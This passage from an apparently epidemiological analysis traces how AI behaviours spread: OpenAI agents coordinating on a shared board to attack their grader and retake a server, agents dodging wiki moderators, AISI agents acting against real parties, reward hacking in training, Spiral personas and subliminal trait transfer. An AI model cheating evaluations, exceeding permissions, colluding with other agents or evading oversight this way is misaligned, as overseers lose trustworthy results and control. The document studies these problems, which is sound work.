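The agents also shared a motive, which makes it harder to say how much of the attack was copying. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work, 25 had received an assignment, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None of the agents tried to alert a human, whereas about a quarter of those in DeepMind's swarm refused to cheat and warned others or reported the flaw.

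New agents kept the board growing, just as each new litter of piglets gave Nipah virus more animals to infect. Many joined after OpenAI launched further groups on 10 and 11 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once. The investigators don't know why but suspect that some outside process ended their runs, so the later fall in activity doesn't show that agents were losing interest.

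### Reinvention on a shared board

Agents on the same board sometimes invented the same thing separately. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, and announced it to everyone, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent found the main message list too long and introduced a mailbox as a new convention, apparently unaware of the earlier one. Other agents did use this mailbox. About eight hours after that, another mailbox appeared, and within seven minutes an agent had looked at it and copied the idea. This is the earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found.

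An investigator who had only the names and dates of these folders would probably have assumed that the second agent copied the first. The agents' written reasoning is the main evidence that it didn't.

### Attackers by model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show that the research model was 19 times as likely to attack, because neither report gives the number of agents OpenAI launched on each model. Wijk and colleagues give only a total, in the tens of thousands, and OpenAI redacted the details.

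The total is enough to show that few agents used the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% of them took part.

The comparison between the models depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each, and those numbers are missing. The search for agents that mentioned the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI launched the same number of agents on each, those on the research model were about nine times as likely to find the board. If it launched nine times as many on the research model, agents on the two models were about equally likely to find it.

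Comparing what agents did once they were on the board doesn't require launch numbers. About 665 of the 700 attackers (95%) ran on the research model and about 35 on GPT-5.6 Sol. That is roughly 62% of the research model's agents on the board and 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference is too large to be due to rounding, but it may not come from the models themselves. Agents that finished before 11 July had no chance to join, and it isn't clear from the reports whether OpenAI gave both models the same amount of time.

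OpenAI could settle much of this. Its report charts the rate at which agents joined the board against how much reasoning they could do, so OpenAI must know how many agents it launched at each level.

### Four candidate reservoirs

If something sustained this behaviour between May and July, it must have been able to pass it to agents with a clean context. The main candidates are the shared server, the research model's weights, training that rewarded cheating, and the impossible tasks.

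Rebuilding the server accidentally tested whether the stored messages were the only reservoir. Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's assurance that the rebuild erased all the messages on the old board. The other candidate reservoirs remained, and agents began communicating again about a day after the tests restarted. If the erasure was complete, the stored messages can't have been the only reservoir.

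Later agents could still pick up behaviours from earlier groups through the server, so they didn't need to originate them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain control of the server. Another late group rediscovered the July board and adopted its system for signing messages, which lets an agent prove that it wrote them.

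The argument that the behaviour originates in the model's weights relies on OpenAI's review of its past training. OpenAI normally gives its agents an official tool for working together. The review found rare cases in which agents in training used improvised channels even when that tool was switched off, and training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI believes the habit began when agents generalised from exercises that rewarded cooperation through the official tool. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

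This makes it likely that the agents of 8 July inherited something, but it isn't clear what. They used a different method from the agents in May, and PHASEONE10841 thought of contacting others only after hours of exploring the server. It doesn't seem to have been repeating a memorised procedure, but it may have inherited a more general readiness to look for other agents and ask them for help.

The best test would be to give the same tasks to a copy of the model saved before 12 May, if one exists. If that copy built boards just as often, training alongside the old board made no difference. Neither report describes such a test, and outside researchers can't run it because OpenAI has blocked access to the model.

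Rewarded cheating could explain why the tendency became stronger. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by trying inputs on a hidden original. It got hold of the original, copied it exactly and earned a reward. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, and that probing of computer systems outside the task also increased in one of them. The rewards very probably amplified the cheating, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The increase alone doesn't prove this, since a model also finds more shortcuts as it grows more capable. If OpenAI had kept using the same flawed exercises, those exercises could have produced the habit in one model after another and would themselves have counted as a reservoir.

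In OpenAI's evaluations, no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If the 93% figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. The agents in May had also faced tasks that they couldn't complete as given.

Part of that gap may arise because an agent that solves its task stops working, while one that can't solve it keeps searching. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work. In the epidemic model, an impossible task raises the origination rate and gives an agent more time to come across what others have left, but the task itself doesn't store a behaviour or pass it on.

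Changing the setting can also greatly change a model's behaviour, even when its weights stay the same. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by more than 99% when the model ran with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. So a tendency in the weights that often causes harmful behaviour under test conditions may rarely cause it in ordinary use.

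The evidence in both reports fits a combination of causes better than any single one, though neither report mentions reservoirs. Training probably made the agents ready to seek each other out. The impossible tasks gave them a reason to do so, and the server let one agent's discovery reach hundreds of other agents. The 6 July experiment can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the tasks, because OpenAI changed neither.

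### The German wiki

The transcripts show agents finding the channel and reading what others had written, so they largely settle which of Wu and colleagues' possible explanations applies to the July board. Agents also gathered on public websites, and those gatherings are much harder to explain.

In September, four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, reported that agents had left about 18,000 posts on DSEWiki, a German programming wiki. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, sets out the timeline:

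| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a different wiki |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DSEWiki |
| 2 June | A human moderator removes the posts as spam |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice that a moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and make backup copies with names that start with ZZZ |
| 22 June | Activity stops |
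| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on another topic |

The researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI's agents from the outside, using several clues that are weak on their own. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI often uses, as do many other companies. Nolan reports that roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. The activity also stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the site. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

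The number of agents that took part is not publicly known. *Ars Technica*'s article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 names, which the agents chose for themselves. One agent could have used several names, or several agents could have used the same one. For the July board, the investigators checked names against transcripts and found that a name usually belonged to a single agent. Without transcripts, nobody outside OpenAI can make this check for the wiki, or tell which model wrote a post or whether the post's author had read earlier ones.

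The wiki shows that agents can start sharing answers without being given an impossible task. Judging by their messages, these agents were answering research questions under a time limit and left answers to save one another time.

It is still unclear how so many agents found the same obscure site. Willison suggests that OpenAI was training the agents at the time, and that knowledge of the wiki was stored in the model's weights because agents that used it did better. Later agents would then have started out knowing where to look. This explanation works only if the tasks were part of training, and the researchers couldn't determine whether they were, according to The Rundown's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions*.

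Agents with the same weights might also have found the site separately by reasoning in the same way. OpenAI had restricted their web access mostly to reading, but certain old wiki programs let visitors change a page despite that restriction. Willison thinks the agents knew this and searched for sites that used such programs. The way the researchers found the posts supports his view. They asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, what kinds of software might have this weakness. Its answers included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, the program behind DSEWiki was second in its list of wikis. So another company's model, with no access to the agents' messages, could identify the right type of site from general knowledge. This doesn't explain why the agents settled on this particular wiki.

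The number of sites gives some further support to the idea of a search, because a search should have led the agents to many sites and a memorised address to only one. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 more websites, with activity both before and after the period the original report covered. However, the count depends on how hard people look, and volunteers were still finding new sites when Axios published *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

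Agents made their first known test edits on a wiki on 11 May, and one left the first note on OpenAI's server on 12 May. The researchers believe that the agents on the websites were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face, because the website agents had permission to use the web. It is therefore unlikely that one group copied the other. Similar training could have given both groups the same habit without either copying the other. OpenAI could check this by comparing the models' training, but it hasn't published which model used the wiki.

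### Agents sharing a public repository

Agents from another company behaved similarly later in July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cyber security challenge with access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without permission.

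One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. According to the security company NeuralTrust, some of these agents thought the account belonged to a competitor, while others recognised another instance of themselves. One of them wrote ground rules for the agents sharing the repository, a public folder of code.

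Most of the unauthorised actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the tendency to act outside a task in this way isn't specific to the weights of OpenAI's research model. Difficult tasks may have contributed again. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But AISI also saw this behaviour in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed.

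Unlike OpenAI, AISI published the number of runs for its two main models, 43 for Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so rates can be calculated. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in a single run, which leaves nine runs with actions for Mythos 5. The actions therefore occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the two models had the same underlying rate and every run was independent, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

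The runs were not independent, though, because later agents could find what an earlier one had left on GitHub. AISI reports that the 19 actions arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. The behaviour may therefore have started independently in only a few of the nine runs, and the 21% combines runs that originated it with runs that adopted it. To separate them, AISI would have to divide the Mythos 5 runs by whether the agent had come across the earlier material before it acted.

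## Personas and prompts that spread through users

OpenAI and AISI could look up what their agents had read and written, but when people carry a behaviour from one chatbot to another, no single organisation has the full record, because the behaviour travels through private conversations and forum posts. The best-known case is the Spiral personas, mystical AI characters that appeared in large numbers in 2025. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) argues that OpenAI's GPT-4o started the vast majority of the cases in a survey of public posts, and that most other large models could keep a persona going once it existed. This is probably the most direct published claim that one AI system originates a behaviour and others only pass it on.

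### How Lopez found the cases

Lopez set out to study psychosis linked to chatbots and read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand. Most did not involve psychosis, but many followed a similar course. Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed, without much confidence, that the total was between 2,000 and 10,000.

In a typical case, a user announced in April 2025 that their chatbot had "awakened". In May the user began posting long statements in the chatbot's name on forums about AI sentience. By June the user and chatbot had a project, such as a manifesto, a campaign for AI rights or a new online community. In July the chatbot was writing nearly all of the user's posts, and some users pasted messages back and forth so that their chatbots could talk to each other. From August, many users drifted back to their old interests. Lopez arranged these stages partly to make the story easier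 to follow, and the order and timing varied widely.

Users passed on two kinds of text, called seeds and spores. A seed is a prompt of a paragraph or two meant to bring out a persona of this type in any chatbot. A spore is a stored description of a particular persona, which its user can paste into a new conversation or another company's model to restore that persona. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half worked.

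### Whether GPT-4o started them

Lopez thinks that almost any model will produce a Spiral persona if the user tries to get one, but that GPT-4o was nearly the only model to do so "out of nowhere". Other models also "woke up", but Lopez found no direct report of this from anyone who hadn't used ChatGPT first, though one user seems to have used only DeepSeek.

Lopez could trace almost all the cases to ChatGPT, but had to infer from circumstantial evidence that the version was GPT-4o. It is also unclear how the conversations began. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed from somewhere else. When a session starts with a seed, the model adopts the persona rather than originating it, so in many of these cases GPT-4o may have been unusually receptive to the persona and not its source.

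The biggest gap is the number of people who used each model. The invented figures below show how much this matters.

| Model | Users | Cases | Cases per million users | Share of cases posted publicly | Cases a survey finds | Found cases per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 million | 200 | 2 | 50% | 100 | 1 |
| Y | 5 million | 20 | 4 | 10% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Z | 20 million | 10 | 0.5 | 50% | 5 | 0.25 |

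Model X has 87% of the cases because it has most of the users, but a user of Y is twice as likely as a user of X to become a case. Even if the survey were adjusted for the number of users, X would appear to have the highest rate, because few of Y's users post about their personas.

Lopez cites one figure that helps a little, an estimate that GPT-4o handled 65% of ChatGPT queries. If all of ChatGPT's models started personas at the same rate per query, GPT-4o would account for about 65% of ChatGPT cases. "The vast majority" could mean 80%, which would make GPT-4o's rate about twice that of the other models, or 95%, which would make it about ten times as high.

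The timing is better evidence against GPT-4o. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, but Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, then a few, then a sudden rise at the start of April. Popularity alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o was already popular. Lopez mainly suspects an update on 27 March. The rise began before OpenAI let ChatGPT remember past conversations on 10 April, though many users credit that feature. If the March update was responsible, only some versions of GPT-4o originated the personas, so the model's name is too broad a label for the host.

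A commenter on the survey suggests that the cause was an especially effective seed that began to circulate in April, rather than an update. A new seed should produce cases first among people who had read the same posts, with personas that share its wording, whereas an update should produce cases at about the same time among unconnected people. Public posts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because users often posted weeks after the persona first appeared.

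### Similar personas without contact

Many users may have arrived at similar personas without copying anyone. Lopez noticed that they were mostly absorbed in their own chatbots, that many of their forums had only about ten subscribers, and that some were upset to find other people posting insights they had thought were their own. The common themes could have come from the models, which learn from many of the same books and websites.

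Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns in its initial training to imitate many characters, including fictional AIs, and that later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the usual choice. As evidence, they report that when they gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding a secret goal, it completed the thought with "making paperclips". This is a stock example from stories of AI takeover, and they think the model's later training is very unlikely to have encouraged it. By the same reasoning, models from different companies could all imitate a mystical, self-aware AI because such characters appear in their training data.

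An earlier example comes from a commenter on Lopez's survey, who in September 2023 had posted similar passages about self-awareness written by Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Others point to the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic observed in conversations between copies of Claude, because Claude's training data probably ended before the posts of April 2025.

Another commenter tested how little prompting a model needs to give mystical replies. Both models given text from a program that strings New Age phrases together at random replied mystically, but none of the models given scrambled sentences from two real mystical books did. A seed might therefore act like the prions mentioned earlier, doing little more than triggering something a model can already do.

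Researchers could test whether seeds only trigger personas or also carry their content by giving several seeds to each of several models. The resulting personas should depend mostly on the model if seeds are only triggers, and mostly on the seed if they carry content. The closest thing to such a test so far is one user's account of condensing a persona into a short text. The user reported that the text brought back the same character in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but that OpenAI's reasoning models soon dropped it. This suggests that the text carried some content, but it is one person's impression, and that person later recognised signs of mania in the episode.

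*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (2025), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, provides controlled evidence that personas can pass through context. The researchers showed models a fixed list of nonsensical, harmless questions, each with one of two possible answers, and varied only the answers to match the persona that had supposedly given them. The models inferred the persona from the answers and then acted on it when answering questions about safety. A persona can therefore pass from one session to another in text that mentions nothing like spirals or awakening, and an investigator who searched for those words would miss it.

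It is also possible that GPT-4o originated thousands of personas separately, while a smaller number of users carried theirs to other models.

### The text as the parasite

*Persona Parasitology*, a February 2026 essay by Raymond Douglas, takes up the comparison with parasites and treats the persona as a symptom of a replicating pattern. Douglas reasons that a user who spreads manifestos is obviously a carrier of the pattern rather than the parasite, and that the same is true of the chatbot.

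In biology, a parasite that kills its host too soon may not spread. Douglas therefore expects the harm a pattern does to depend on how it spreads.

| Route | What the pattern needs from its user | Harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship with a chatbot | Weeks or months of regular use | Low, and some patterns may be beneficial |
| Posts on forums | The ability to post and persuade | Can be higher |
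| Text that enters a later model's training data | One upload | Can be highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No pressure to limit it |

Douglas predicted that patterns would specialise in different routes within about a year. That would be a noticeable change from the 2025 cases, in which one user often used all of these routes. Features that help patterns spread, such as asking users to post seeds, should last, while spirals and alchemical symbols should be easier to replace. It would count against the theory if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, or if individual personas commonly spread by several routes.

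Checking this would take a second survey using the same methods, and nobody seems to have published one as of December 2026. A commenter on Douglas's essay says, without giving figures, that new cases stopped appearing at scale once GPT-4o was gone. If so, the pattern depended heavily on one model and didn't adapt to later ones, whereas an evolving parasite might have. But Douglas had warned that if the personas stayed rare, there might be too few rounds of copying for distinct strains to develop, so the absence of such strains would not be strong evidence against the theory.

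The same commenter suggests a simpler explanation, that training for engagement taught GPT-4o to produce vaguely spiritual text for users who responded well to it. If so, the behaviour comes from the weights, and the seeds contribute little. Another objection is that a chatbot could rewrite a prompt to suit its reader, which would be faster than evolution by trial and error. Douglas accepts that this may happen but still expects selection to play a large part in shaping prompts, as it does with human customs that people follow without knowing why they work.

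The comparison also leaves out why users take part. One reader of Lopez's survey likens it to an account of Christianity as an infectious text that never mentions what Christians believe. Someone who believes that a chatbot is a suffering being has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf. The same seed could spread widely from one user and stop with another user of the same model because they believe different things.

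### What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

If GPT-4o started most cases, new ones should have become rare once people could no longer use it, while existing personas could have survived on other models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for the final time on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026). Developers could still use it in their own software, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

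The August removal affected many more people, so it is the better natural experiment. Lopez noticed a clear slowdown from that month but, when a reader asked about the trend, guessed that the number of cases was still growing. Some new cases appeared to have started after 7 August. The survey came out in September, which left little time to observe any change, and GPT-4o was available again for most of that time.

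We can learn even less from the February removal about how often GPT-4o started personas, because the people still using it had chosen it deliberately and many may already have had a persona.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on timing. It analyses 185 reports of harm to mental health collected through a support group's website. Of the 86 reports that included the month the harm began, most listed one from April to September 2025. This fits the idea that GPT-4o was responsible, but the group stopped collecting reports on 2 February 2026, 11 days before GPT-4o's final removal. Some of the decline after September was also inevitable, since people whose problems began in December or January had little time to report them.

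ChatGPT appeared in 68% of the reports, which Morrin and colleagues say may reflect its market share. The figures don't distinguish between versions of ChatGPT. The form for relatives and friends listed ChatGPT and three companion or role-play services by name but left Claude and Gemini under "other", which may have made people less likely to report those two. Some of the reports probably involve Spiral personas, but the total is not a count of them. The raters found delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 47 of those the person believed the AI was conscious.

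Even a sharp fall in cases after GPT-4o's removal wouldn't prove that GPT-4o had originated them, because removing a model also stops it from copying. In the invented example of models A and B, B originated only one case in ten but did most of the copying. Removing B would cut the total from 100 cases a month to about 13, so an observer might conclude that B had originated nearly all of them.

### Tests of how far models feed delusions

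AI researcher Sam Paech created Spiral-Bench to test how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas. The model under test holds 30 conversations of 20 turns each with Kimi K2, which plays a trusting and suggestible user. When the test came out in August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points for safety and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*.

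The ranking depends on what kind of person the simulated user is. Claude Sonnet 4 did badly on Spiral-Bench but well in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), a similar test by Tim Hua. Hua's characters were under obvious stress from events such as divorce or job loss, and he suspects this made Claude more careful.

Test results can also depend on how and when researchers access the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website and through the API, using 14 opening messages, one of them about spirals. On the website, GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did. But results from the website and the API were quite different, and one API version behaved in the opposite way when the researchers retested it two months later. A score for "GPT-4o" from one day and one interface may therefore not describe the model that users talked to in April 2025.

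In the most realistic test, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected real chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They selected 589 passages, most about 20 messages long, and had other models reply at each point where the original chatbot had replied. The next message always came from the original chat, so a model's replies could not change the course of the conversation. The table shows how often replies contained the delusion-related behaviour under test, such as endorsing a delusion.

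| Source of the replies | Share with the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original chats, mostly with GPT-4o | 86% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11% |

These results support Lopez's claim that many models can continue what GPT-4o began. They don't support the claim that GPT-4o sustains the personas more easily than other models do, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 went along with delusions more often. The figure for the original chats is high partly because Moore and colleagues picked passages in which the behaviour had occurred. The live chatbots may also have had memories of earlier conversations, which the test left out.

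Models were more likely to go along with a delusion after a longer conversation. With 100 more earlier messages in view, delusional replies were about 4 percentage points more common, even after accounting for how often the chatbot had already given such replies. The adoption rate can therefore change within a single session.

None of these tests measures how often a model starts a Spiral persona by itself, because in all of them the user or the earlier conversation supplies the ideas. An origination test would need an enormous number of ordinary conversations with no mystical content. Using Lopez's figure of 800 million ChatGPT users, 2,000 to 10,000 cases would be one for every 80,000 to 400,000 users. Some of those cases started from a seed, so the origination rate would be lower.

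### What a cohort or case-control study would need

Epidemiologists define a population first, then count the cases that arise in it. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, propose doing the same for AI agents, because incident reports without a defined population give neither rates nor valid comparisons. They describe a cohort study that treats each agent as a person, its model as its genes, and the number of tasks it has completed as its age. Researchers give every agent the same work without telling it to behave in any particular way, then record what it does and what happens afterwards.

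In a pilot study, 200 agents running on nine models each completed 18 tasks. In 18% of the tasks, an agent went beyond its assignment, for example by searching outside its folder. The odds of an agent doing so were about twice as high if it had already opened a file in the folder that it didn't need (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). Something else, such as a confusing moment in the task, could lead to both, so this doesn't show that one caused the other.

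The pilot did not study behaviour that spreads between agents. Jiang and Colditz also adjusted for the model, because they wanted to measure the effect of an agent's earlier actions. To find out which models originate Spiral personas, researchers would have to compare the models themselves. They would need to enrol users who don't yet have a persona, record which version of which model each user has, note when someone pastes in a seed or reads posts about awakened chatbots, and follow people who switch models.

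At the rates above, a cohort of a million ChatGPT users would produce only about 3 to 13 cases, so a cohort study would need access to company records on a very large scale. A case-control study needs far fewer people because it starts with people who already have a persona and compares their histories with those of similar people who don't.

Suppose 90 of 100 people with a persona had used GPT-4o in the month before the persona appeared, compared with 65 of 100 people without one. The odds of having used the model are 9 to 1 in the first group and about 1.9 to 1 in the second, so the odds ratio is nearly 5. If personas are rare, they arise nearly five times as often among GPT-4o users as among other people in the study population. If 90 of the 100 people without a persona had also used GPT-4o, the odds ratio would be 1, and the model's large share of cases would reflect only its popularity.

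The comparison group must come from the same population as the cases. If researchers find the cases on Reddit, they should compare them with other Reddit users who would probably have posted about a persona if they had one. Lopez's survey had no such group. It lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors of a Spiral persona, but these may be just as common among other people who post on the same forums.

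Researchers would also have to allow for differences between the people who use each model. After August 2025, only paying subscribers who selected GPT-4o could use it in ChatGPT, and they may already have been more attached to chatbots. Raters who decide what counts as a case shouldn't know which model the person used, because the decision is often difficult. In the study by Morrin and colleagues, paired clinicians agreed only 71% of the time on whether a report described delusions.

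To separate starting from copying, the study would need each person's first conversation with the persona. Cases without a seed or any other earlier exposure would give each model's origination rate. Comparing that with the rate among people who had pasted in a seed would give its adoption rate, using the same correction as for Vaid's cheating experiments. A company could also measure how much an update changed both rates by giving it to a random half of its users a few weeks before the rest, so that users' choice of model would not bias the comparison.

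## Behaviours passed on through training data and model descent

A seed prompt pasted into a chatbot affects one conversation, but text that enters a model's training data can affect every conversation the model has afterwards. The most direct way is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", usually to get a smaller or cheaper model. The teacher may belong to a competitor. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) cites an Anthropic report of a large-scale attempt to extract models' capabilities to train rival ones. Developers also have models write synthetic training data, such as documents and example answers. Some AI-written text also gets into training data by accident, because people post it on the web and developers later collect it.

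If each model in a series is trained on the previous model's outputs, a trait could pass from the first model to the last. The last model would then look like the trait's source unless someone examined how it was trained.

### How a trait passes through unrelated data

Removing every mention of a trait from the training data may not keep it out of the student. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and named the effect subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment, which has six steps:

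1. The researchers instruct a model to love a particular animal, such as the owl. This is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter rejects any answer that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on these numbers, without the instruction about owls. This is the student.
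5. They fine-tune another copy, the control, on numbers from a model that never had the instruction.
6. They ask the student and the control to name their favourite animal.

If the student names owls more often than the control does, it must have acquired the preference from the numbers, because the two models were otherwise trained identically.

The effect can be very large. When the teacher was instructed to favour Donald Trump instead of an animal, a student built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Inspecting the data would probably not have revealed the cause, since a simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did little better than guessing.

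The effect is also erratic. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a smaller effect in Google's Gemma and almost none in Ministral, a French model. Some Qwen students became less likely than the control to name the teacher's favourite animal, for example when it was the elephant or the dog.

Ordinary prose can also pass on a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a favourite animal to paraphrase texts, then filtered out unfaithful paraphrases. Training student models on the rest raised their preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference spread even when the texts contradicted it.

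Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour this way, but most follow-up work uses harmless preferences, which are easy to count. Researchers know much less about how readily harmful behaviour spreads through unrelated data.

### Which models can catch a trait

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning, number sequences mostly transmitted a trait only if the teacher and student shared a base model or closely matched in behaviour. Their mathematical analysis suggests why. If two models start with the same weights, the small adjustments that help the student imitate the teacher's numbers also tend to move it towards the teacher in other ways. A model with different weights may learn the same numbers through adjustments unrelated to the trait.

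Later experiments support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. It trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A student with the same base model as the teacher improved from about 27% to 59.8% accuracy. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control.

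But the limit isn't absolute. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of answers. The Llama student named them in only a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, investigated which kinds of relatedness matter. They used families of small models, mainly Pythia, some of which share their starting weights but not the order of their training data. To compare models that differ only in starting weights, they had to train two themselves, because the published models meant to differ only in that way turned out not to. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control,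 and how much it typically rose in those runs.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
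| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model therefore helps transfer greatly but isn't required. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so transfer between different models may be weaker in practice.

The range also depends on the training method. In one form of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information than a finished text. With this method, Tang and colleagues passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage.

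Passing on a trait and acquiring one turned out to be separate abilities. The smallest Pythia model passed the bear preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. A test in which a model teaches a copy of itself could therefore miss a model that transmits traits well but learns them poorly. The epidemic model needs separate measurements of transmission from model A to model B and from B to A.

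Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Many of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues observed the effect under full fine-tuning, though in a far smaller model.

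Nief and colleagues also found that the trait usually appears only when the student is tested with the same system prompt (its standing instructions) as in training. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with its training prompt but in only 12.9% with an empty one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's preference can also appear in the student as a different but related one, so an investigator who looks only for an exact match may miss a case.

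### Ten generations of owls

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten generations of student models. They first trained three teachers on text about owls. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers each teacher generated, another fresh copy on numbers from that student, and so on. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The first generation of students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The base model without this training mentioned them in none of 300 answers.

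With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but a probe of their internal activity still detected a shift in the same direction as in the teachers. The researchers took the average difference in activity between a tenth-generation student and the base model, and added it to the activity of an untouched copy of the base model. That copy began to mention owls, even with the empty prompt. The students had evidently kept something of the trait without showing it. An investigator who tests a suspected ancestor with only one prompt could therefore wrongly clear it. The study doesn't establish whether a model that shows no sign of a trait under any prompt could still pass it on.

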